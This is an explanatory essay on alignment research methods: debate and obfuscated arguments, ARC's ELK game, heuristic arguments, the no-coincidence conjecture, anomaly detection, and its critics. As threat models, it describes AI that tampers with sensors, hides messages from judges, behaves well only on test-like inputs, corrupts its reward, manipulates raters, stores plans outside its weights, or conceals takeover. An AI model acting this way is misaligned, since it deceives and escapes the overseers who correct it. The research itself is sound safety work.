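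Even a complete solution to obfuscation would leave the other ingredients. One commenter asked what happens if human judges are always too ready to believe claims that sound positive. Alice writes the subclaims, so she could exploit this. Irving called it a big issue, because consistent human error can make the full argument unsafe even before debate shortens it. Brown-Cohen and colleagues also worry that debaters could hide information in their subclaims, much as ARC's breaker had reporters hide messages in their answers.

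*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) makes the broader criticism that work on AI alignment has tended to use safety cases to justify finished systems, whereas established safety engineering uses them throughout a system's life to find and reduce hazards. The debate sketch is partly an exception, since its authors use it to decide what research to do next, but this doesn't make it evidence that any existing system is safe.

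### Agreement about the problem, not the solution

Barnes and Christiano's break has been more widely accepted than the objections to amplification. Irving, the lead author of the original debate paper, has worked on several responses to it. AISI's safety case requires a solution, and Guan and Hou describe obfuscation as a core failure of recursive debate. *How to Avoid Debate* (2026), which studies single-prover protocols, cites it as a limitation of debate. Most of these researchers belong to a small field, and several have worked together, so their agreement is not fully independent.

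The written rules helped because a defender of debate could not appeal to some unspecified component. But the history suggests that the experiments mattered more. Irving and others already knew about the theoretical worry, and it had not stopped work on recursive debate. The experiments showed that the problem arose in ordinary arguments and persisted after several reasonable attempts to fix it. The people who found it also wanted debate to work, and Christiano had helped to invent it. The formal statement then defined the problem precisely enough for other researchers to prove that a new protocol met some conditions and to find the mistake in the first proof.

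Prover-estimator debate did not settle what would count as a solution to obfuscated arguments. Barnes was impressed by the mathematics but did not think it should greatly change anyone's view of whether such arguments are a problem. In 2020, she and Christiano had asked how to distinguish dishonest arguments from honest ones that look the same. A judge could always stay safe by rejecting both, and she did not think the new protocol solved the original examples. Pfau thought most people who knew the problem would find it significant news that only completeness was at risk.

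They also do not know how often the problem will arise. Barnes thought it plausible that her recipe would fail for many claims, given fairly weak assumptions about what the debaters know. The honest debaters in her experiments might also have done better with several independent lines of evidence. But she also cited Christiano's example of translating between two languages when no one speaks both, where a model may have learned the answer but have no compact, stable argument for it.

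Pfau suggested a test in which debaters can see a textbook's proof and the judge cannot. The debaters argue about whether the proof uses a particular theorem. A dishonest debater could present a different proof that is also correct, so the honest one would have to explain which proof a textbook would naturally choose. Pfau did not know what independent evidence for that would look like.

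## From failure stories to formal conjectures

Unlike the debate theorems, ARC's judgments about the SmartVault depended on what its researchers found plausible. Christiano had hoped that alignment research would stop depending on such judgments, as cryptography had, and he gave two examples of that change in *My research methodology*. Stories about leaked secrets led to the formal definition of semantic security. The inventors of zero-knowledge proofs, which convince a checker that a statement is true without revealing why, worked with intuitive notions of "cheating" and "learning" before they could define them. Christiano conceded that most of theoretical computer science gets through this informal stage quickly, partly, he thought, because academics prefer tractable problems. Very few people had taken his approach to alignment, so it wasn't clear that the field was slow.

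### Wei Dai's pessimism

In the comments, Wei Dai said the analogy with cryptography had made him a lot more pessimistic, and asked why it had not done the same to Christiano. He linked to examples of systems that had failed despite their security proofs, and asked what Christiano would do if nobody could be confident that the definitions and assumptions behind an "alignment proof" were correct.

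It is easy to argue for pessimism. Cryptographers took decades to turn a rough idea of security into today's definitions, and the first public-key algorithms deployed all turned out to be breakable. Alignment's concepts are harder to define than cryptography's, and its experiments are harder to run. If researchers get no further than a roughly correct idea, it may do harm by making developers feel safe enough to go ahead.

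Christiano replied that he wasn't sure, and that concrete cases of analyses going subtly wrong might change his mind. In his experience, theorists easily think of hypothetical attacks, but people normally don't care enough about security to act on them. He expected somebody had described attacks on Dai's examples before anyone built them. He also thought a layman with theoretical training, such as himself, could take almost any real system with a security proof and quickly find an attack that the proof does not cover. He suggested SSH, a standard protocol for logging in to remote computers, as a test, and guessed that somebody already knew of a material weakness in its theoretical model.

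He also doubted the analogy with cryptography. Alignment seemed to him more about not creating an adversary in the first place, and he did not know whether that game behaves like the cryptographer's.

If Christiano is right about SSH, Dai's examples mainly show how far a theorem can be from the system it describes. This is not very reassuring, because even if we can use a formal definition to determine whether an attack succeeds against that definition, the real system can still fail in a way that nobody included.

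### Looking for the reason behind a prediction

After the ELK contest, ARC began to look for the reason the predictor expects the camera to show a diamond, instead of for an honest reporter that would tell the owner whether the diamond is in the vault. On ordinary days the reason is that the diamond is there. If the camera would show a diamond for some other reason under a plan the AI proposes, the owner can reject the plan without knowing what the trick is. Mark Xu explained this idea, called mechanistic anomaly detection, in a 2023 interview with Filan.

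To automate it, the Alignment Research Center (ARC) needs a definition of a "reason" that a computer can apply. Requiring a proof would be too strict, since nobody can prove much about what a large network will do. ARC therefore turned to heuristic arguments, which mathematicians use to estimate things they cannot prove. It described formalizing these arguments as central to its approach to ELK.

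Twin primes, which are pairs of primes that differ by two, are a standard example. Around one million, roughly one number in 14 is prime. If *N* and *N* + 2 were prime independently of each other, both would be prime about once in 190 tries. This estimate relies on the presumption of independence, which means treating two things as unrelated until somebody finds a connection. Here there is one, because *N* and *N* + 2 are either both odd or both even. Allowing for this doubles the estimate to about one in 95. Another connection, which involves multiples of three, lowers it to about one in 127. Each observation improves the estimate, but a better heuristic argument could always revise it again, whereas a valid proof stays valid whatever anyone notices later.

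ARC wants a formal language for such arguments, and an algorithm that uses an argument about a network to estimate how the network will behave. No person has to understand the argument, which might be as large as the network. That matters because amplification failed in the builder-breaker game when teaching people everything the predictor knows turned out to take too many resources. An explanation that only a computer has to process would avoid this problem, if one exists.

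### The no-coincidence conjecture

The belief that it does exist comes from the mathematician Timothy Gowers's principle that if an apparently outrageous coincidence happens in mathematics, there is a reason for it. For example, if the digit 3 made up 11 per cent of the digits of π instead of 10, mathematicians would expect an explanation, though perhaps not a proof. The Alignment Research Center's *A computational no-coincidence principle* (2025) restates this for reversible circuits. A circuit is a network of logical gates that turns one string of bits into another, and it is reversible if each gate's output determines its input.

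Let *C* be a reversible circuit with 3*n* input bits and 3*n* output bits. Let P(*C*) be the property that no input ending in *n* zeros gives an output ending in *n* zeros. The conjecture is that there exists a polynomial-time algorithm V, which reads *C* and a string of advice π, such that:

- for every *C* with property P, there is some π, of length polynomial in the size of *C*, that makes V accept;
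- for 99 per cent of random reversible circuits, no such π exists.

Property P is the outrageous coincidence, and π is the explanation. With *n* = 10, about a million inputs end in ten zeros. If the circuit scrambled its inputs at random, each of these would have a 1 in 1,024 chance of producing an output that also ends in ten zeros, so we would expect about a thousand such outputs. The chance of getting none is roughly *e*^(−1,024), which is less than one in 10⁴⁴⁴. Some circuits still have the property. For example, a circuit that flips every bit turns the final zeros into ones, and its advice could be a single line describing this.

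The 99 per cent figure makes the conjecture believable. With 100 per cent, it would be equivalent to NP = coNP, which most computer scientists doubt. It would mean that every circuit with the property has a short proof of it. The weaker version allows V to make mistakes, as a heuristic argument may. Suppose a circuit leaves its first *n* bits unchanged and scrambles the rest. It has about a 37 per cent chance of having property P, so V ought to accept it on that evidence, and will sometimes be wrong.

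ARC discarded two drafts before this one. The first concerned circuits whose single output bit is always 1. V could check these without advice by running them on a few random inputs. The property was also unsurprising, because many natural ways of generating random circuits mostly produce circuits whose output never changes. The second draft fixed only the first of these flaws. Anyone who knows the mathematics can confirm that both drafts fail.

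### What would refute it

A critic could refute the conjecture by showing that more than 1 per cent of random circuits have property P, because V would have to accept all of them. Jacob Hilton, an ARC researcher, wrote that ARC would have to abandon the conjecture if the property turned out not to be an outrageous coincidence, though he thought this very unlikely. A critic could also show that every possible V either rejects all short advice about some circuit with the property or accepts advice about too many random circuits.

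Neither refutation depends on ARC's opinion of the critic's story. But the second may be impossible in practice. If NP = coNP, there is a V that never makes a mistake, and the conjecture is true as long as the property is rare. So a proof that every V fails would also prove that NP ≠ coNP, a famous open problem. A critic would more likely show that the conjecture conflicts with some other unproved assumption. ARC doesn't expect anyone to prove the conjecture either. It thinks the conjecture, if true, is probably independent of the standard axioms of mathematics, because nobody could rule out a circuit that has the property by luck. A particular V would be a much easier target, and ARC considers it realistic to find one that probably works.

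In the SmartVault example, the breaker won whenever nobody could show that training would avoid the human simulator. The same uncertainty does not refute the conjecture, because a critic has to prove it false. A refutation would therefore count for far more than a break in the ELK game, but will be far harder to get.

The exact statement let outsiders work on the conjecture without asking ARC for rulings. *Amplifying the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture*, a 2025 post, strengthens the conjecture using an extra assumption. In *refuting NCP*, a set of personal notes on earlier versions of the conjecture, awestover guessed that the principle holds for many "squishy systems" for "dumb reasons" but not in general. ARC similarly worries that the conjecture might be true for reasons unrelated to structure. Some V might work with advice that explains nothing, in which case the conjecture would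 be true but would not express what ARC believes.

### Estimating without sampling

In 2025 the Alignment Research Center (ARC) also took up a goal that it could test on a computer. Suppose that developers have a reliable but slow detector of catastrophic actions and want to know how often a model would set it off. They could run the model on random inputs and count how often the detector fires, but this works badly for rare events. ARC's *Competing with sampling* (2025) gives an example in which the detector fires only if three conditions hold. Each holds for one input in a million, and their independence can be inferred from the model's structure. The chance of a catastrophe is then 10⁻¹⁸. Estimating it by counting would take about 10¹⁸ runs, while estimating the probability of each condition separately would take about three million runs in total.

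ARC's matching sampling principle holds that an estimator that uses knowledge of structure should never do worse than sampling. For any type of network, there should be an estimator that reads a short explanation of the network and predicts its average output. If the estimator is given as much time as 1/ε² runs of the network would take, its squared error should be at most ε² times the variance of the output, which is what sampling achieves. The first version of the principle was flawed because the explanation could simply contain the answer. ARC fixed this by requiring good estimates, on average, for randomly chosen questions about the network.

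The estimator must also be "mechanistic", meaning that it may not assume that untested inputs resemble tested ones. Suppose a network has about a million possible inputs, and a simple heuristic argument puts its average output at 0. The estimator tries 100 inputs and gets 1 every time. Sampling would now give an estimate of 1, but a mechanistic estimator gives 0.0001, because it has no explanation for why the other inputs would behave like these. This restriction matters because a model might behave well only on inputs that look like tests. If the network does always output 1, ARC believes that a short explanation of this exists, and the estimator should not give 1 until it has that explanation.

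ARC has no formal definition of "mechanistic", but it says it has "strong enough opinions about what counts" to guide its research. Deciding what is mechanistic therefore requires discretion, much as deciding what was "plausible" did under the ELK rules, although anyone can measure speed and accuracy.

By these measures, the Alignment Research Center (ARC) has made progress on networks with random weights. Its algorithm uses statistics of one layer, such as means, variances and higher-order correlations, to estimate those of the next. In 2025 ARC had an empirical demonstration and a sketch of a proof. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, a 2026 post by an ARC researcher, reports that the algorithm estimates the average output more efficiently than random sampling. ARC has since opened a contest with the company AIcrowd to improve on its algorithms for such networks. Entrants can check their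 estimates against a network's actual average, a kind of check that was not possible for ELK proposals.

ARC has much less to show for trained networks than for networks with random weights, which have learned nothing. Hilton's October 2025 talk, *Low probability estimation*, covers experiments on small transformers, the type of network behind modern language models. Methods that used the network's internals beat naive sampling, but the one inspired by ARC's own ideas did worse than a stronger baseline. ARC reported substantial but incomplete progress on two-layer networks in which only the second layer is trained. According to the 2026 post, ARC does not fully understand a single non-trivial problem that involves learned structure, and continued failure on simple examples would be "a huge red flag".

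Most cryptographers believe that any program can be scrambled so that its code reveals nothing, to an observer with limited computing time, beyond its output for each input. If a network's weights could hide its workings in this way, studying the finished network would be hopeless in the worst case. ARC therefore plans to record each piece of structure as it forms during training. It hopes that this will take no longer than the training itself, and considers doubling the total computation a small sacrifice to avoid catastrophe, though the ELK report had allowed the builder only a little extra computation.

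### Objections from a former ARC researcher

David Matolcsi worked at ARC from October 2023 to January 2025. He had volunteered to write up its plans, but never managed to describe them in a way that sounded right to Christiano and Xu. After leaving, he published *Obstacles in ARC's agenda* (2025), with ARC's support, to explain why he had become sceptical. In the second post, *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection*, he notes that what counted as a good enough explanation of a model's behaviour was always a little fuzzy. ARC had chosen two practical tasks, detecting anomalies and estimating low probabilities, to make the goal more concrete.

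His biggest worry concerned facts that have no explanation inside the network. A language model follows "Barack" with "Obama" because its training text did, and the reasons for that pattern lie in American politics. Anyone explaining the model has to accept this as a brute fact. But if they may also accept as a brute fact that the model behaves well whenever someone asks it to, the explanation is useless for safety. ARC planned to use a measure of explanation quality to decide which facts deserved more effort. Matolcsi replied with the example of a model that has learned that apples fall and that the Moon orbits the Earth, but has no theory that connects them. A good explanation would seem to derive both from gravity. The search for explanations might then use all its resources rediscovering Newton's theory and never reach the facts about deception.

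Another objection used the SmartVault. People often explain events by somebody's goals. For example, a shop has food because competent staff want to stock the shelves. Any short explanation of a world full of agents will need steps like this. But if the explanation of the video is that a competent AI wants the camera to show a diamond, that explanation fits an AI that guards the diamond and an AI that tampers with the camera equally well, so no anomaly detector could use it to tell them apart.

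The second objection is close to a counterexample in ARC's own sense, because it describes a specific bad explanation that would pass. The first is a dilemma that applies to a whole class of methods, and answering it requires a distinction that nobody had drawn. Matolcsi could not show that no such distinction existed, because the methods didn't yet exist. Yudkowsky had faced the same problem in 2018, but Matolcsi had worked on the plan for more than a year and was still criticizing something that kept changing.

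One of ARC's researchers first answered Matolcsi that a theory of heuristic arguments would be worth having even without the two tasks. After discussing it with others, he conceded that Matolcsi was basically right, and that no realistic application to alignment could avoid the question of brute facts. A later reply, apparently written by Christiano in 2026, changed the plan. ARC now aims to explain everything about a purely computational system. If a chess program wins less often after losing its queen, for example, ARC should be able to predict by how much, more accurately than by playing out games. Brute facts enter only through real-world data, and there ARC would prefer simple facts, such as "Obama follows Barack", to complicated ones, such as "this model always behaves well", which is about as complicated as the model.

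The reply fairly called the new answers bolder and more falsifiable, but they also make the task more ambitious. It addressed only part of the objection about explanations by goals, the case where the vault's AI hires people or builds another AI to do the work. It agreed that ARC's method could not guarantee that the new AI would be aligned. Matolcsi thanked ARC for the update but said he was no longer close enough to the work to respond.

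### How much a refutation would settle

In *Returning to ARC* (2026), Christiano announced his return as ARC's executive director and reduced its plan to two bets. The first is that all computational phenomena have good explanations, which he thinks is very likely. The second is that explaining what a network does is not much harder than training it, which he thinks is less likely than not. He gives ARC about a 10 per cent chance of reaching its most ambitious goals before AI makes its researchers' work obsolete. Because the bet is now "specific and falsifiable", he thinks that if it fails, there is a significant chance of finding out within 6 to 12 months. ARC cannot yet explain even the simplest trained networks, and he would regard success on AlgZoo, its collection of tiny models, as a huge milestone.

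The second bet is very close to the question on which amplification lost, which was how much computation it would need, except that ARC now hopes gradient descent can find the explanations too. Under the ELK rules, a breaker could describe a world in which gradient descent can't find them, and by Christiano's own estimate that world is more likely than not. ARC has in effect accepted an assumption about the world that it would not have allowed a builder to make in 2021, to get a claim that experiments can test.

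The no-coincidence conjecture is further from practice. ARC has written that a refutation might make it lose faith that networks can be explained and change direction. Someone who never saw how circuits bear on language models would have no reason to react. Trained networks might have explanations even if some strange circuits do not. Even if every circuit has an explanation, finding it might take too long.

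One commenter on Christiano's announcement rejected the link to alignment altogether. The commenter described alignment as a relation between a model, the people it serves, what they meant and what happens as a result. The same computation may be help in one setting and manipulation in another, so even a complete account of it would not show which parts matter. A reply elsewhere in the discussion, apparently by Christiano, explains how ARC would try to avoid the problem. Users of its system would ask how likely it is that something would look horribly wrong if they investigated, and the estimate should jump when the model begins an attempt to take over. The system would never report that a model is "trying" to do so.

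The reply acknowledges that this would not catch a takeover hidden so well that an investigation would find nothing. To handle that case, ARC would have to refer to the causes of people's observations as well as the observations themselves, which is the purpose of mechanistic anomaly detection. According to ARC's 2026 post, nobody has yet turned that idea into a well-defined conjecture, and work on it is mostly on hold.

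## Critics who did not accept the game's verdicts

Christiano's method for testing proposals like amplification did not settle the disagreement about it. Yudkowsky and his colleagues at MIRI thought alignment was harder than the game suggested, because a breaker can win only with a failure that somebody can describe. Other researchers thought the game discarded promising methods over failures that might never happen. Both groups accepted some of the counterexamples but disputed what followed from them.

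### Alignment as an invariant

Part of the dispute predates the 2018 exchange. In a 2017 Facebook conversation, Yudkowsky gave what he called an oversimplified, straw description of it. He wrote that Christiano treats "learn this function" as a basic operation that machine learning can probably perform faithfully, and wants to combine many such operations into something aligned. Yudkowsky thought even the first operation would be fatal, because a model powerful enough to predict complicated human judgements would contain an optimizer with its own aims, just as natural selection, which favours reproduction, produced humans who want things other than reproduction.

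He illustrated this with AIXI-tl, a theoretical agent that considers every program below a certain length and running time. Suppose one of the programs that make its predictions is hostile. It can make false predictions about the results of actions the agent never takes, since nobody will check them. It can use these to steer the agent into a situation where the agent must predict the solution to a puzzle the program has set. The puzzle uses a one-way hash, a function that is easy to compute but infeasible to reverse, so only the hostile program has the solution. It then out-predicts all its rivals, and the agent comes to depend on it.

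Christiano called the description mostly correct and agreed that an arbitrarily large black box would kill the people who used it. But he didn't think anyone would have to face one unaided. He argued that before developers train an aligned AI with an IQ of 200, they can train one with an IQ of 199. Gradient descent changes a model in small steps, so the gap between the smartest aligned AI available and the one in training would always be small. He wanted to maintain alignment as an "inductive invariant", preserved at every step, rather than add it suddenly to a very powerful system.

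Buck Shlegeris, Christiano's co-author on the 2018 amplification paper, guessed Yudkowsky would answer that an aligned AI with an IQ of 199 would be very handy, but that developers probably wouldn't get one. Even to produce a dumb aligned model, they would need a learning algorithm powerful enough to also produce hostile optimizers. Training a long series of imitations would also be uncompetitive, so somebody else would build the smarter agent directly.

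Christiano replied that the first step needs only a subhuman AI, like those that already existed, so anyone who thought that step impossible should be willing to say what current systems could not do. Shlegeris, still guessing at Yudkowsky's view, said that the networks of the time would need features such as attention, memory and hierarchical planning before they could help much. He said the hostile optimizers would appear along with those features.

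Yudkowsky's AIXI-tl story has most of what ARC later required of a counterexample, since it describes a particular bad program and how it wins. Christiano accepted the general point for black boxes of unlimited size, but the story didn't apply to his gradual version. To break that version, a critic would have to describe a step that starts with an aligned overseer and ends with a misaligned model. Shlegeris came closest by listing features that might make such a step dangerous, but he didn't describe how any of them would.

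### A strange failure or the default

The original text of *My research methodology* described egregious misalignment as "an extreme and somewhat strange failure mode". Christiano felt that developers should be able to avoid it no matter what experiments revealed about neural networks. Yudkowsky found the description bizarre, since both of them considered such misalignment the default result of optimizing for almost anything. He worried that newcomers, such as somebody at DeepMind, might conclude that a giant model trained on human ratings would be safe unless its developers added "some unusual extra special code".

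Christiano reworded the passage because two people had found it confusing, but he defended the idea with an analogy. A malicious file could, when unzipped, make a computer record every keystroke and send the record to a remote server. He argued that programmers should be able to rule this out whatever the logical facts about compression turn out to be, even though it is in some sense the default for software written without extensive precautions. In his view, few failures are so clearly different from what anyone wanted that one can hope to avoid them in the worst case, and even those aren't necessarily easy to avoid.

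Yudkowsky had already argued that alignment was worse than ordinary insecure software, because programmers who leave a buffer overflow in their code (a bug that lets data spill into the wrong part of memory) could have looked up how to prevent it, but nobody could yet show in detail how code that avoids misalignment should work. Another commenter pointed out that most possible bridge designs fall down, yet a person could consistently win money by betting that newly finished bridges will stand. Someone, apparently Yudkowsky, replied that such bets rely on somebody being able to sketch a bridge that wouldn't fall.

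A third reader objected to Christiano's feeling that such a failure must be preventable. The reader replied that pulling the pin on a grenade and sitting on it is preventable too. Christiano agreed that he was claiming little more than this. He reasoned that the failure seems preventable and that this intuition doesn't depend on any experiment, so perhaps whether alignment can be solved doesn't either.

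Yudkowsky offered no counterexample in this exchange and didn't need one, since Christiano's post had already rejected plain human feedback. They disagreed about what would happen if nobody found a better algorithm. Christiano estimated that his greater optimism about new alignment techniques might account for a 25 to 50 per cent reduction in the total risk. More of the disagreement came from his belief that "winging it" would probably work long enough for early AI systems to change the situation completely. He would therefore still be more hopeful than Yudkowsky even if ARC's breaker won every round.

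### The human simulator on both lists

In June 2022, Yudkowsky published a long list of reasons to expect artificial general intelligence to kill everyone. Christiano responded the same month with *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, which lists 19 agreements and a larger number of disagreements.

Yudkowsky and Christiano agreed on at least one counterexample, the human simulator. Yudkowsky's list includes a very similar point, that a model that fits people's ratings perfectly will also learn their predictable mistakes. Christiano includes a similar point among his agreements. He thinks an AI that learns from examples of what he would do if he were trying to be nice is more likely to imitate the physical process that produced the examples than to acquire a general habit of niceness.

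Christiano and Yudkowsky disagreed about how much a failed technique shows. Christiano thought Yudkowsky was too quick to become pessimistic about research on a problem when a technique didn't immediately solve it. In the game's terms, a break defeats one strategy, or sometimes a whole family of strategies, but to show that the builder cannot win, a critic has to cover strategies nobody has thought of yet. Christiano wrote that critics must engage with "the existential quantifier where future researchers get to choose implementation details". By the same reasoning, he thought MIRI's failure to find a formula for corrigibility was little evidence that corrigibility is unworkable.

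Yudkowsky wrote that people could probably build an aligned superintelligence in six months if they had a textbook from a hundred years in the future. But he thought that nobody was on course to find the method in time, and that the first serious failure would leave no one alive to try again. The game cannot test this claim, because a builder has unlimited attempts and no deadline.

Yudkowsky and Christiano also disagree about how likely an AI is to have concepts that people do not share, which is the breaker's favourite scenario. Yudkowsky expects AI thought to be "utterly alien". Christiano thinks this is very unclear and that Yudkowsky is wildly overconfident about it. Yudkowsky therefore roughly expects what ARC treats as a worst case. A commenter who compared ARC's and MIRI's work understood MIRI to be quite sceptical that anyone could solve ELK in the worst case. MIRI was instead encouraging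 developers to build AI that thinks in more human ways, which would make the problem easier.

One disagreement bears directly on amplification. In 2018 Yudkowsky doubted that a weak AI could imitate people closely enough. He later argued that human words reveal too little of human thought to train a powerful system by imitation alone. Christiano found this plausible but not obvious. He thought five years of progress in language models had raised the odds, perhaps to about even, that imitating human thought would be economically competitive by the time AI begins to transform the world. He couldn't tell whether Yudkowsky should have lost credit for a wrong forecast, and wished Yudkowsky would make explicit forecasts.

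### The sharp left turn

Nate Soares, who led MIRI at the time, discussed ELK in *On how various plans miss the hard bits of the alignment challenge* (July 2022). He expects a "sharp left turn", when an AI quickly becomes capable in many new domains but its alignment does not carry over to them. Soares argued with an imaginary version of another researcher, Ryan Greenblatt, because Christiano had been on holiday when Soares last tried to understand ELK. He warned that his imaginary opponents might be stupider than the real ones.

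Both of his objections rely on an analogy with human evolution:

- **Where the new abilities come from.** Humanity's sudden growth in technological knowledge accumulated in its culture, while its genes changed little. An AI's latest abilities might likewise come from something other than gradient descent. Developers who detected bad behaviour might then be unable to correct it quickly by further training.
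- **Whether the reporter can keep up.** Imagine scanning the brains of mammals throughout their evolution and learning to decode what they see. Then one species invents language and starts to reason about topology, and the scanner is of little use for interpreting that. A reporter could fail in the same way when an AI's concepts change rapidly.

If the reporter did keep up, it would need to be capable enough to decode an alien mind. The developers would then have to keep the reporter honest through its own sharp left turn. Soares considered this the original problem again, so he thought the plan depended on the hard part already being solved.

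Christiano replied that ARC does look for abilities that would extend far beyond training. It considers an AI that has a robust causal model of the world, one that deduces more from true premises through longer chains of logic, and one that keeps learning by trial and error after its release. For each, ARC asks whether a proposed alignment method would extend as far as the ability does, and adds any gap to its list of problems. He had also thought about sources of ability other than gradient descent and found real problems among them, but none that seemed a deal-breaker. For the reporter, he proposed assuming that a good one exists before a single step of gradient descent and asking how to find a good one afterwards. This applies the inductive invariant of 2017 to ELK.

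He found the rest too vague to help. He wanted to know what the AI is computing after its left turn, so he could ask whether the reporter would still track it. Without that detail, the second objection seemed to him to show only that ELK might be unsolvable.

He also questioned the evolutionary analogy. In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, he had argued that animal breeding is a better comparison for training, because developers can choose what to select for. He thought people bred for friendliness and deference would quite likely be friendly and deferential across the present range of human ability, though the method might break down far beyond it.

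John Wentworth, another alignment researcher, objected to the demand for concrete detail. In a deliberately uncharitable summary, he said Christiano was assuming that finding a faithful, concrete version of the problem is not the hard part. If it is the hard part, Wentworth argued, a researcher who works only on clear failures will automatically fail. He compared the demand to saying that nobody has any idea whether an updated vaccine works until a large clinical trial is complete. He thought researchers who see similar obstacles in many plans should take the pattern seriously even before they can define it. He also thought Christiano's approach would systematically produce plans that ignore unknown dangers.

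Christiano answered with a parable about a cryptographer who notices that messages are vulnerable to an attacker sitting between sender and receiver, and works on a better way to distribute keys. A sceptic tells him that the real difficulty is that security is hard, and that somebody with a true security mindset would not spend time on minor fixes. Christiano thought people with that mindset spend most of their time on concrete risks. He was willing to generalize from a series of failures, but nobody had shown him a set of plans that survived every describable difficulty and then failed because of a sharp left turn. He said that a good argument that plans will fail would count against his view if it didn't let anyone tell a concrete story about how, but he had not seen such an argument.

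Under ARC's rules, Soares had not yet broken a proposal. His account of the left turn, like Shah's story against every algorithm, has placeholders instead of a mechanism. His brain scanner example is a case of ontology mismatch, the difference in concepts that the ELK report had already used to defeat imitative generalization. Christiano answered the objection by using the builder's right to ask for more detail. Soares could reasonably reply that the missing detail is part of the danger, since people may not be able to describe a new kind of thinking before they meet it, but the game has no way to score that reply. Christiano expected Soares and Yudkowsky to say that he was concrete about the parts that don't matter and pushed all the difficulty into the parts he was still vague about.

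### An AI with pencil and paper

Gabriel Alfour of Conjecture, an AI safety company, came closer to supplying a mechanism when he and Christiano debated in writing on 11 December 2022. They discussed a simple scheme in which one AI proposes plans and another helps people to evaluate them, much as amplified helpers would. Alfour suggested how it might fail:

1. The supervising AI and the humans are good at evaluating plans that extend one day into the future.
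2. The planning AI learns to avoid bad plans on that scale.
3. It gains a new ability and can now plan years ahead.
4. It proposes a plan that does its damage over a much longer period. The humans and their assistant see nothing wrong and approve it.

Christiano said the third step relied on magic, and asked where the new ability comes from and why the supervisor doesn't gain it too. In his scheme, the planner and the supervisor are two parts of one model and learn from the same data. If the planner consults a calculator, the supervisor sees the result. Alfour answered that training on increasingly hard real-world tasks would eventually produce a general ability to invent new methods, with unpredictable results. Christiano compared this to a story with the step "and then a miracle occurs".

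In Alfour's other story, which could happen even if the supervisor kept up, a deployed AI might keep notes on the internet, so that its knowledge and decisions are no longer entirely in the network's weights, where researchers know to look. This is a concrete version of Soares's first objection, because an AI can accumulate notes much as humans accumulated culture. Christiano agreed that even a workspace as simple as pencil and paper lets an AI carry out kinds of thinking that do not happen inside the network alone. He accepted that the network and its workspace together could deliberately and creatively disempower everyone without anything inside the network representing that fact.

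This is the closest any of these critics came to an accepted counterexample, but it would not win a round of the ELK game. The breaker must show that the model gives a false answer despite knowing the true one. In Alfour's case the network may not know the true answer, in which case an honest reporter that reads the network would have nothing to report. ELK's narrow definition made it precise enough to play as a game, but it also excludes a danger that Christiano considered possible.

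He did not think it refuted his plan. If an AI is dangerous mainly because it will build or join a larger system that is hard to align, the danger is a consequence of its plans, and evaluating consequences is the supervisor's job. A critic would still have to explain whether the evaluations overlook the larger system, whether the AI is unable to make them, or whether it ignores them. Alfour thought such consequences become harder to see as systems grow more complex. They agreed that the tools they had discussed, such as interpretability and training on human feedback, would do little about this risk.

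### Working on the worlds one expects

Rohin Shah's response to the same post by Soares was very different. He agreed that the plans he favours do not deal with a sharp left turn, but defended this because he thinks such a turn is unlikely and he is trying to solve alignment in the worlds he does expect. His plan was to make human oversight as strong as possible, so that it detects problems in both an AI's actions and its reasoning. Geoffrey Irving had taken a similar attitude to the hard cases for amplification. By Christiano's account, Irving wanted a method good enough to work in practice.

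Christiano also thought that more than the worst case mattered. He wrote in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* that his research focuses on cases where almost every factor works out badly, but that much of humanity's chance of survival may come from easier worlds. He argued that reasons for hope can add up as reasons for fear do, since any one of several fortunate facts might be enough. But he agreed with Yudkowsky that nobody should pick a convenient assumption and plan around it, because even if alignment turns out to be easy, it will probably be easy in a way nobody predicted.

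### Demski's defence of the game

Abram Demski, another MIRI researcher, argued in 2022 that the game doesn't need the worst-case standard. He saw it as a cooperative exercise in which both players map the possible plans. The builder is responsible for not dismissing good plans, and the breaker for not accepting bad ones. If the builder claims only that a plan will probably work, a far-fetched counterexample is not enough to refute it. The builder can respond by explicitly assuming that such cases are rare, and the breaker then has to argue that they are common enough to make the assumption unsafe.

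Demski thought that readers often mistake a breaker's move for a forecast. His example was wireheading, in which an AI takes control of its own reward signal. Researchers argue that reward signals alone cannot rule this out, but a reader of the literature might conclude that they are sure it will happen. A plan that relied on AI systems to wirehead would be about equally doomed, because the breaker would ask what happens if they don't.

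He continued the example for another round. An AI that receives feedback only on its present situation can never learn that corrupting the feedback is bad, because once it has done so the feedback is favourable. One proposed remedy is for people to rate hypothetical situations as well, so that they can give a low score to an imagined case in which the AI has tampered with its reward. The breaker replies that the AI might manipulate the raters, wherever they are, and the builder has to come up with a new answer.

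In Demski's version, the kind of objection is also informative. A breaker who thinks a whole plan is doomed should produce a counterexample that defeats many similar plans at once. If the breaker can find only a fiddly technical flaw, the plan is probably ready to be stated more precisely. Demski hoped this would connect Christiano's approach with MIRI's. Players who keep getting stuck on the same words, such as "agent" or "optimization", have found the concepts that MIRI wants to clarify.

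He proposed to measure a finished plan's safety margin by how many of its assumptions can fail while at least one good argument for its safety still holds. Suppose there are three assumptions and three arguments, each of which uses a different pair. If any one assumption fails, the argument that uses the other two still holds, so the margin is one. He admitted that authors could inflate the number by accepting weak arguments, and that the field could not yet argue confidently that even one safety measure was adequate.

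### Turner's objection

Alex Turner, who posts as TurnTrout, objected that in his experience, builder-breaker reasoning leads researchers to assume one speculative danger after another until they are exploring "a tiny and contorted part of solution-space". They then conclude that basic reinforcement learning won't work, instead of asking under what conditions an AI would come to model its own feedback process at all.

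Turner described a simple case in which developers first train a network to predict and imitate ordinary data, then reward it for approaching diamonds but not other objects. At the start of the second stage, the network probably has some concept of a diamond, and he conjectured that it does not have a detailed model of its own training. The early rewards would therefore strengthen whatever connects the diamond concept to action. Once the network reliably approaches diamonds, training has little error left to correct, so a motive based on the training process may never develop. Turner accepted that this argument might fail, but he thought researchers could test parts of it by locating the concepts that guide such a network's decisions and watching how reward changes their influence.

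Demski answered that a builder is free to make this argument, and that running an experiment can be the builder's next move. Turner conceded that he was criticizing the game as he remembered people playing it, not necessarily as Demski played it. His criticism still applies in part to the ELK rules, under which the breaker wins even if it is only unclear which reporter training will find. Turner saw that kind of uncertainty as a reason to investigate. A researcher who abandons the simple method at that point may spend years on complicated alternatives to something that would have worked.

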